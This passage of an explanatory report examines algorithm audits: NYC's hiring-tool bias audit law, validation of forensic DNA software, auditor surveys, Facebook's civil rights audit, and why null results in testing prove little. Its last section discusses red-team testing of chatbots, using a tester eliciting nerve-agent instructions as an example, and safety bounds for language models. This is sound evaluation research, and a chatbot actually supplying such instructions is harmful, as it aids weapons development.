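Auditors often had trouble getting data. Vendors did not want to release information about their products or their customers' applicants, and nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers sometimes blocked access. Auditors who did get data had little guidance about which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing so, but readers of the published summary would be unable to verify that.

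Some employers had not recorded applicants' race or sex. The rules forbid auditors from guessing, but interviewees said guessing persisted, often based on names. One client with no data on sex assumed its applicants were half men and half women, because that is roughly the split in the US population. If 80% were men, the selection rates would be badly wrong for both sexes.

The law requires an "independent" auditor, which it defines mainly as one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, which makes these audits second-party, although Groves and colleagues describe the auditors as third-party. Some early audits were internal, done by another of the employer's own departments, which the employer considered independent.

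Interviewees disagreed about how close an auditor should be to a client. Many sold advice on data management or legal compliance along with the audit, and two firms found the advice more lucrative than auditing. Others pointed out that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor argued instead that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. That may well be true, but working closely with a client also gives the auditor more business to lose by delivering an unwelcome result.

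One auditor gave a more encouraging account, saying that the law, though highly imperfect, had got clients to think about responsible use of AI. The auditor compared clients' reactions to "the stages of grief", with clients first claiming they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the results. Auditors have an interest in saying that their services do good, but the account at least suggests that some employers learned something they had not wanted to know.

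### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of the audits themselves, *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

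In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with the view that audits only exonerate. Employers and vendors paid for these audits and then published results that might help a plaintiff.

The 53% figure is compatible with Wright and colleagues' count of nine low ratios in 386. It is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, an audit with 30 ratios would contain at least one about half the time. The later study also covered more audits.

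For the same reason, the figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Some of the low ratios may come from small groups, where a few applicants can shift the result. All of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest had no clear pattern.

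The data was often poor. The rules let auditors use invented or simulated "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In one audit, the scores came from a random number generator. Roughly half of any large group will score above the median on random numbers, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 even if the hiring tool is biased. Another audit used test data that produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, so it couldn't have detected a biased tool either.

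Audits that used real data had a different weakness, because the law lets an auditor pool records from many employers and many kinds of job, and lets an employer publish the pooled result as its own audit. At pymetrics, pooling hid adverse impact in dozens of individual positions. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted identical results from audits of HireVue tools, all conducted by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling would explain this. An applicant to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in the audit had applied there.

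### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors leave applicants out of the impact ratios if nobody recorded their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half.

To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest impact ratios that each group could have had. Suppose that *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, that the tool selected *s* of them, and that *x* applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

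*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most-selected group, which the researchers hold fixed, gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45/0.5, or 0.90. Another 20 applicants do not state their race. If all 20 are Black and the tool rejects them all, the selection rate for Black applicants is 45/120, or 0.375, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If the tool selects them all, the rate is 65/120, or about 0.54, and the ratio rises to 1.08.

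The researchers also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be Black.

| Assumption | Black applicants in total | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 unknown applicants are Black | 120 | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Ten of the 20 are Black | 110 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

In audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption, 28% could have been below 0.8.

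Both numbers count the cases in which the published data cannot rule out a ratio below 0.8, including those where the published ratio was already below 0.8. Both assume the extreme case in which the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group, so neither estimates how many tools have an adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. They also doubt the milder assumption, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

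Employers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, which the law does not require. If the tool in the example selected nine of the 20, and all 20 were Black, the ratio would still be 0.90 (54/120 divided by 0.5). The ratio would be lower if, among the 20, most of the rejected applicants were Black and most of the selected ones were white, but the possible error would be much smaller than it is now.

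### Claims of having passed

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so no tool can pass or fail an audit under it, but some auditors and vendors have claimed or implied a pass. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that showed every result for a tool in green, for "clear", although the audit had used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to report how many applicants were in each group.

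BABL AI, the auditing firm whose staff argued that audits should end in a determination such as a pass or a fail, stated whether tools had "passed" its standards. It said that Eightfold's matching model had passed, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by the firm that recorded a failure. The firm's standards may be lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published the results.

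Gerchick and colleagues do not want to ban such verdicts. They think a clear conclusion would help applicants and legislators who cannot interpret a table of ratios, provided auditors follow published rules for reaching it. Under the present law, each auditor can choose the criteria for a verdict as well as apply them.

When the law took effect, NBC News made it sound stricter than it is, reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law requires a company to publish some ratios, however bad they are. This is better evidence for the legitimation argument than the experiments with certification labels, because here a narrow test was publicly described as proof of something much broader. However, it does not establish that applicants or employers believed the report.

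### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the identical HireVue audits. The firm sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

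The 17 potential violations had not been fully investigated, so the department may not have missed all of them. But its single finding is hard to rely on because it had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out companies that had published nothing, which were the most likely to be ignoring the law.

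The department relied mostly on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system did not work well. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain about a missing audit unless they know that the employer used a covered tool, and null compliance makes that difficult to know. The Comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

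The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since the Comptroller had criticized the department for barely looking. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and examine audits more carefully. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

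### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since come under more aggressive leadership. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The next month, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, pricing algorithms and customer-service chatbots.

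Under *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 could make more audits public and expose more of the defective ones. But it could not stop an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5 if the employer had commissioned a proper audit, published the figure and notified applicants.

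## Forensic DNA software: audits that satisfy a weak standard

American crime laboratories have a written technical standard for testing the software that interprets DNA evidence, where a bad result can help send someone to prison. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found that five test reports from four laboratories could all count as compliant with that standard while missing its aims. The reports fell short even though a written standard should leave less room for empty compliance than New York's hiring law, which lets auditors decide much of their own method.

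### What the software calculates

A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people. Their profiles overlap, and some of the DNA may be too faint to detect. Probabilistic genotyping software models these uncertainties and calculates how strongly the mixture supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. The two leading programs are STRmix and TrueAllele. STRmix's developers say that 91 American laboratories were using it in March 2025 and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

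Before running STRmix, an analyst has to enter the number of people who contributed to the sample. A person has at most two alleles, or genetic variants, at each site the laboratory examines, so ten alleles at one site imply at least five people. Analysts often get the number wrong, because people share alleles, faint alleles go undetected and the equipment produces false signals.

The program then calculates a likelihood ratio:

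likelihood ratio = (probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the DNA result if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed DNA to the sample, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence, so a ratio of 1,000 does not by itself mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If the other evidence leaves 10,001 people, including the suspect, equally likely to have contributed, the odds on the suspect start at 1 to 10,000. A ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%.

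This distinction matters less when the ratio is very large. In *United States v. Anderson*, a firearms case that Judge Matthew Brann (2023) decided, TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Even if everyone on Earth had been equally likely, before the test, to have left the DNA, that ratio would make the odds that the defendant left it more than 1,000 to 1.

But the ratio can mislead if the analyst's assumptions are wrong. Analysts usually assume that the unknown person in the calculation is unrelated to the suspect and the other contributors. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Legal Aid Society, NACDL and the New York State Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers warn that under this assumption, someone who never touched an object can get a high ratio because a relative did.

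### Why laboratories validate it

The developer tests the software first, but each laboratory has its own equipment, analysts and kinds of sample. The FBI's quality standards therefore require each laboratory to run its own tests before using the software in criminal cases, according to *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, a draft from SWGDAM, a national working group on DNA methods. These tests, which laboratories call internal validation, are a first-party audit because the laboratory will operate the system it tests.

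Staff prepare mixtures of known people's DNA, run the software, and count false positives (ratios that support someone who did not contribute) and false negatives (ratios that count against someone who did). One purpose is to establish the range of samples for which the software works acceptably. If it does well on mixtures of up to four people but badly on five-person mixtures, the laboratory should not use it on those.

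Jin and colleagues studied ASB 018, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). The *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, from the board's parent organization, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, describes ASB 018 as a minimum standard and lists finding the software's usable range as one purpose of validation.

### The five reports

Jin and colleagues looked for validation reports in the only central public repository they knew of and found five, all on versions of STRmix. They listed every sentence in ASB 018 that uses "shall" to set a requirement for internal validation and turned each into a question about the reports. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading, under which all five reports complied.

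They then compared the reports with the aims they found in the standard and its factsheet. One aim was to test the software together with the analyst who operates it, but two of the laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors in their main tests of its errors.

| Laboratory | Report completed | Number of contributors entered | Claims compliance with ASB 018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City medical examiner | 2016 | Analysts' estimate | No |
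| Colorado Bureau of Investigation | 2018 | Analysts' estimate | No |
| Palm Beach County Sheriff | 2019 | True number | No |
| New York City medical examiner | 2021 | Analysts' estimate | No |
| Maryland State Police | 2024 | True number | Yes |

In real cases, nobody knows how many people's DNA is in a sample. In New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in samples they had undercounted. Palm Beach and Maryland could not have found this problem in their main tests because they had excluded analysts' estimates.

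None of the five reports ruled out any type of sample because of the failures the laboratory had observed. New York's 2016 report said that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". The 2021 report said that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and rerun the program, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. Colorado's report advised caution. Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios as inconclusive, in one case those between 0.001 and 1,000. This is sensible, but it does not catch a false positive with a ratio of a million.

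There were also signs that ESR, a developer of STRmix, had done part of the work. In a memo at the front of Colorado's report, the laboratory's quality director wrote that ESR had submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on New York's 2016 report. The notice is weaker evidence than the memo, because Jin and colleagues think laboratories used a report template from the developers. If ESR's staff did run the tests, the results are weak evidence of how the laboratory's own analysts would perform.

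### How the wording allows it

Much of the standard's weakness comes from its verbs. The table lists some of its requirements with the minimum that Jin and colleagues thought would satisfy each one.

| Wording of the standard | Least that would comply |
|---|---|
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system | The laboratory had some part in conducting or reviewing the study |
| Studies "shall address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each |
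| Studies "shall also consider" the effect of miscounting contributors | Some part of the report considers an effect on the system's behaviour |
| The laboratory "shall perform sufficient studies" to address variability | A test of at least two samples that captures one source of variability |

Sensitivity is the software's ability to support true contributors, and specificity is its ability to reject everyone else. A laboratory can "address" both without saying beforehand what error rate would be too high. All five reports said that ratios for true contributors should be "high" but did not define the word. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected, but it had never stated what it expected, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure.

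The standard also has separate requirements for performance and for the analyst's choices. A laboratory can meet both by measuring error rates with the true number of contributors, then changing that number in another experiment to see whether the ratio rises or falls. Neither experiment measures how often the software errs when analysts supply the number.

The standard repeatedly refers to the software's "limitations" but never defines them or requires a laboratory to list them. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader approves the documents that demonstrate compliance.

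Some of this vagueness may be justified. The standard's annex explains that methods will vary between laboratories, and a laboratory that analyses only two-person mixtures does not need to test five-person ones. But a standard could let each laboratory choose its own range and error limits and still require it to write them down before testing.

### Limits of the study

Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports exist, so five is a small sample. All five concern one program, and two came from the same laboratory. Three were finished before the standard was published, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. So the study is better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories respond to it.

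The result also depends heavily on the permissive reading of the standard. Few assessors would accept two samples as "sufficient", and at least one laboratory seems to have read the standard more strictly. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* lists a state police laboratory that adopted the standard in October 2023 but did not count itself as fully compliant until May 2025. The annex on documentation was among the provisions it had not yet implemented. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, had treated the main documentation requirement as met simply because a report existed.

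Even a stricter assessor would have had trouble checking some requirements. Test samples must represent the range of casework the laboratory intends to analyse, but none of the five reports stated that range. As with New York's hiring law, an outsider cannot tell whether the requirement was met.

The study may also have missed some limits on use because Jin and colleagues examined only validation reports. A laboratory could put a limit in its interpretation protocols and leave it out of the validation report. A separate clause of ASB 018 requires laboratories to derive these protocols from validation, but Jin and colleagues did not include that clause in their list of requirements.

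Two of the researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence, and each appeared for the defence in one of the cases below. This work gives them a stake in the subject, but also experience of dozens of validation studies that the public cannot see. The study does not show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

### Compliance as evidence in court

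Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, partly by considering whether standards govern the method. In Anderson's case, the state police laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, so the police sent the data to Cybergenetics, which analyzed it with TrueAllele, the software it makes.

The government submitted a document in which Cybergenetics explained, paragraph by paragraph, how TrueAllele complied with ASB 018. The defence disputed compliance with one provision, on testing the software with fresh data. Brann rejected the objection, found that TrueAllele complied and held that this "weighs in favor of admissibility". The state police had never validated TrueAllele, but Brann thought this immaterial because Cybergenetics had done the analysis. Cybergenetics had thus made the software, validated it, run it on the evidence and written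 the statement of compliance.

Brann's ruling supports the legitimation argument more firmly than the experiments with certification labels do, because he expressly counted compliance in the software's favour. Compliance probably did not decide the case, though, since he also relied on peer-reviewed studies, measured error rates and the software's wide acceptance among forensic scientists. The case concerned TrueAllele, so the gaps in the STRmix reports do not show that the evidence against Anderson was unsound. Cybergenetics also ran the data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios.

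An appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) acknowledged that the defence disputed parts of the company's compliance summary but left that dispute to cross-examination at trial. Anderson had pleaded guilty after losing the motion, so there was no trial. Courts in Hawaii, New York and Louisiana have since relied on Brann's opinion, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

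Validation can also help the defence. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota found STRmix valid for complex mixtures of up to four people and admitted only some of the evidence. In 2025 a New York court excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used. According to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, the court's reasons included gaps in the laboratory's capability and the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. The government has appealed. Other challenges fail. The same month, Judge Lemieux (2025) refused to exclude STRmix evidence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*.

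The fullest example is *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, a 2024 ruling published by FindLaw. The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for mixtures of up to five people. Its earlier limit was four because the computer crashed with five. An analyst judged that a swab from a gun contained DNA from five people, and STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million in favour of Ortiz being one of them. Krane, testifying for the defence, found twelve alleles at each of several sites, which implies at least six people. The analyst thought two of the alleles were false signals but could not rule out a sixth person. The court excluded the result because the laboratory had not validated the software for six people.

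The court could do this only because the laboratory had set a limit, which ASB 018 does not clearly require. Even a clear limit works only if analysts count the contributors correctly. In a 31-laboratory study that the court cited, analysts got the number wrong for 64% of five-person mixtures and all six-person mixtures, always by underestimating it. If analysts nearly always count six people as five or fewer, a rule against using the software on six-person mixtures will exclude very few of those mixtures.

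## What auditors say about their own field

Crime laboratories have a written but weak standard for validating DNA software, while people who audit other algorithms mostly devise their own. In autumn 2021 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed the field, and 7% of the auditors who answered said their audits followed a standardised framework and set of tools. Their report, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, remains a standard reference, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites it as evidence that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections.

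### Who answered the survey

The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations who audited algorithms or did closely related work. They held ten interviews, including ones with Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue, and Frida Polli of pymetrics. They then sent a survey to people on the list and later opened it to anyone through social media and the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that Buolamwini founded. Of the 152 respondents, 57 came from the list and 95 from the public appeal. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit.

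The best-known findings have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Use a standardised framework and tools | 7% | Auditors (number not given) |
| Call current regulation of audits "sufficient" | 1% | All 152 respondents |
| Gave a link to audit results when asked | 9% (4) | 43 auditors |
| Lack a commitment from auditees to fix problems by a set time | 65% (28) | 43 auditors |
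| Lack the power to require changes before a system goes live | 53% (23) | 43 auditors |
| Have recommended changes that the auditee did not make | 80% | Auditors (number not given) |

These are small numbers. Even if all 56 auditors answered the question about frameworks, 7% would be four people. If the 43 auditors were a random sample, the true share without a commitment from auditees could be from about 50% to 78%. But they were volunteers, and readers of an advocacy group's newsletter are probably more critical of the industry than a typical auditor at a consulting firm. About 60% of the auditors were American, and only one each came from Africa, Asia and South America.

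The 80% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it includes anyone who ever made a recommendation that the auditee did not carry out. An auditor with 19 accepted recommendations and one rejected would count, and most experienced consultants have also had a recommendation rejected. The 65% figure is more troubling, because those auditors had no assurance that the auditee would deal with what they found. The answers about regulation are out of date, since the survey closed shortly before the New York City Council passed its hiring law.

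### Secrecy and access

The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Only seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. Others may not have bothered to look for a link, so more than four may have published results.

About 82% of respondents said the law should require auditors to disclose results, though they split almost evenly between full disclosure and disclosure of a few key measures. O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure herself because clients "simply won't hire me". A legal duty would solve that problem because clients could not get a more discreet audit from another auditor.

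The secrecy also makes it hard to check what auditors say about their own methods. Of 46 auditors, 19 said that involving the people most at risk of harm was critical to their work, but only two linked to documentation that showed it.

In the survey, no first-party auditor reported lacking the necessary access to data or technical details, but 58% of second-party auditors (contractors) and 50% of third-party auditors (outsiders) did. With at most 16 people in one of these two groups and 11 in the other, the samples are too small for the difference between them to be meaningful. Still, it is surprising that about half the contractors lacked the access they needed, since they might be expected to see more than outsiders do.

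### Should the law define an audit?

Almost all respondents (95%) thought the law should require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. About 47% wanted the law to define what an audit entails, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines without a specific definition.

Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, predicted that "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses" would supply audits if the law required them without defining them. O'Neil feared that legislators would define audits and "then it'll be too narrow". She had a commercial reason to worry as well as a principled one, because her firm's method relied on interviews, which a purely statistical definition would leave out.

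New York's law has since given both positions some support. It doesn't require auditors to check whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, and it let one auditor use randomly generated scores. The two positions are therefore easier to combine than they appear from the vote. A law could set a minimum list of questions, let auditors add to it, and still strictly limit which data they use.

Auditors disagreed about whether a bias audit can look only at outcomes. Among all respondents, 74% rejected the idea that an audit can ignore a system's code and methods. Only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors rejected it, though these two percentages represent a handful of people.

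The researchers also asked respondents to rank 13 possible policies. Certifying systems that pass an audit came near the bottom, which should reassure critics who worry about companies advertising a pass. Accrediting auditors also came near the bottom, with 75 people ranking it last, but this is less reassuring because some of them would have had to earn the accreditation. Costanza-Chock and her co-authors accepted that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups, but still recommended considering it.

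### Facebook's civil rights audit, 2018–20

An organization's refusal to make commitments before an audit matters most when the auditors are critical, as they were at Facebook. The company hired Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, in 2018 after pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, and she led the audit with Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. According to *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), the company had not at first promised to publish any reports, and its top managers were not actively involved. Campaigners got the company to change both.

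The auditors consulted more than 100 organisations but examined only the main Facebook app in the United States. Their harshest criticism concerned three posts by President Trump in May 2020. They thought two of the posts suppressed voting, the third spread hateful or violent speech, and all three broke Facebook's own rules. Facebook disagreed and left them up.

The chapter on algorithms was milder, partly because the auditors knew less. Facebook had built a tool, Fairness Flow, to check whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. Teams did not have to use it, and some did not have it. Murphy and Cacace could not judge whether this and other trial schemes worked, because the schemes were new and the auditors lacked full access to the details. They recommended making fairness guidance mandatory for every team that builds models and testing existing models regularly.

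Facebook had no duty to follow any of this advice. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, called such recommendations "a road map without a vehicle" in a remark quoted in the German Marshall Fund paper.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later published its own counts of what it had done. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended during last year’s civil rights audit* gave the figures for November 2021, and Austin's (2023) *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress* gave those for March 2023.

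| Status of the 117 recommendations and actions | November 2021 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 65 | 97, including ongoing work |
| In progress | 42, including ongoing work | 11 |
| Declined | 2 | 6 |

The rise from 65 to 97 does not show how many items Meta completed, because Meta had moved ongoing work from one category to the other. It may have completed many in that time. The total number of items finished or in progress went from 107 to 108 in 16 months, while the number refused tripled. Engadget reported that the changes Meta had not committed to in 2021 included some on algorithmic bias.

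The audit led Meta to create the post of vice-president for civil rights, which Roy Austin filled in 2021, and a civil rights course, which more than 50,000 employees took. But a company that adopts recommendations voluntarily can also drop them. The auditors had wanted Facebook to add civil rights experts to its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms in new products. Taylor (2022) reported in Fortune that Meta had cut the team. In January 2025 Meta moved to end fact-checking, and Axios (2025) reported that Austin was leaving the same week. According to Capacity Media's *Meta slammed over DEI and moderation cuts* (2025), the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then quit Meta's civil rights advisory group, complaining that the company had not consulted the group about its changes.

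The auditors' pay does not explain any of this. Murphy and Cacace published a damning report even though they had business to lose. Both had agreed to go on consulting for Facebook after the audit, and Cacace's law firm was helping to develop its staff training.

### Many tools for testing, few for what comes next

Similarly, auditors have more tools for finding problems than for getting them fixed. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools, including checklists and guidelines as well as software. They counted 184 for choosing or managing standards and 116 for analysing a system's performance. Only 13 helped people campaign for changes after an audit, and two helped auditors communicate their results.

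Despite the complaint that the field has no standards, one count found 184 tools for them. Of these, 75 were statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 included any code or data. One auditor at a civil society group was unsure what to measure even where a legal benchmark existed, and asked, "What are we auditing for?" With so many statements of principle available, a company can probably find one that it already satisfies.

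The shortage of communication tools is weaker evidence of a problem. An auditor can publish a report without special software, and no software can make a company act on it. Ojewale and colleagues' 27 interviews, with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, better show what gets in the way. One interviewee described an auditee blocking publication, and another described one unduly restricting the audit's scope. A third said that companies usually admit only auditors who will "say nice things" about the technology. Another said that some organisations hire outside auditors because they fear the legal risk of doing the work themselves.

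A data journalist warned that more access "can actually be a trap", because a company controls what outsiders see, and preferred to collect a system's outputs from outside. That approach also has risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. It first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backed down after the agency called the claim inaccurate. A year earlier, when Facebook published its civil rights audit, *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, by its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg (2020), had urged other companies to undergo one.

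Ojewale and colleagues also warned that tools can contribute to audit-washing, for example when an auditor measures the accuracy of software that claims to predict criminality but ignores the ethical objections to it.

The findings from these interviews broadly match those of the 2021 survey, but they are not a fully independent check. Raji worked on both studies, and the interviewers found many participants through their own professional networks.

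### Has practice changed?

No later survey appears to have repeated the 2021 questions, so it is unclear whether more than 7% of auditors now use a standardised framework. The closest comparison, *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), drew on 34 interviews in seven countries. It found that audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and tended to lack external reporting, measures of success and robust involvement of the people affected. Auditors working under New York's hiring law described similar trouble with data and confidentiality in 2023 and early 2024.

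*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed documents on audits of whole AI systems rather than single components. More than half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor, which the review attributed to the likely absence of enforceable standards. The review also found little systematic adherence to a standard and concluded that these audits were closer to evaluations than to formal audits.

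Confidentiality may also make the field harder to study. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined published audits of online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It says that interviews with the auditors would have been useful but might be impossible because of nondisclosure agreements. The study could therefore analyse what the auditors reported doing, but could not verify that they had done it.

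Governments have started looking at auditors' qualifications. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held discussions with companies that sell AI assurance, a broad term that includes audits. The department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, concluded that several problems were limiting the market's quality and growth. One was uncertainty about which standards to apply, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The government promised to develop a skills framework and work towards a recognised profession, although respondents in 2021 had shown little enthusiasm for accreditation.

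*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluations of frontier models. The standards include requirements for evaluators' independence and call for pay that does not depend on the results.

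## Why finding a harm proves more than finding none

Better standards could make audits more careful, but finding no harm would still usually prove less than finding one. Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a nerve agent, and a chemist confirms that they would work. That one case shows that the chatbot can provide such instructions. If the tester instead tries 1,000 times and gets nothing dangerous, that is a null result, meaning that the tester looked for a harm or capability and did not find it. A null result limits how common the harm can be under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the harm never happens or that it is just as rare under other conditions.

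Researchers often overlook this. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (2023) examined 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts and classified 174 of them (63%) as claims that there was no effect.

### What 1,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of every other time. The probability that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

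(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the upper limit at 95% confidence. It is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, the true complication rate could still be about 3%.

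For 1,000 tests, the formula gives 0.299%, or about one failure in 334 uses. If people use the system ten million times a day, that is about 29,900 failures a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 29,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such limits in later calculations, in an effort to be conservative, may get bad answers. But a tester can easily miss a harm that matters. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and at ten million uses a day it would fail about 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude replies,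 but not if each one helped someone with a weapon.

At least for a single prompt, testers can prove a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer more easily than an upper limit close to zero. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. If they have classified the answers correctly, the chance of a harmful answer is at least this sum. To prove an equally certain upper limit close to zero, they would have to find harmless answers that make up nearly all of the probability, and there are far too many possible answers for that.

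### Whether the tests resemble real use

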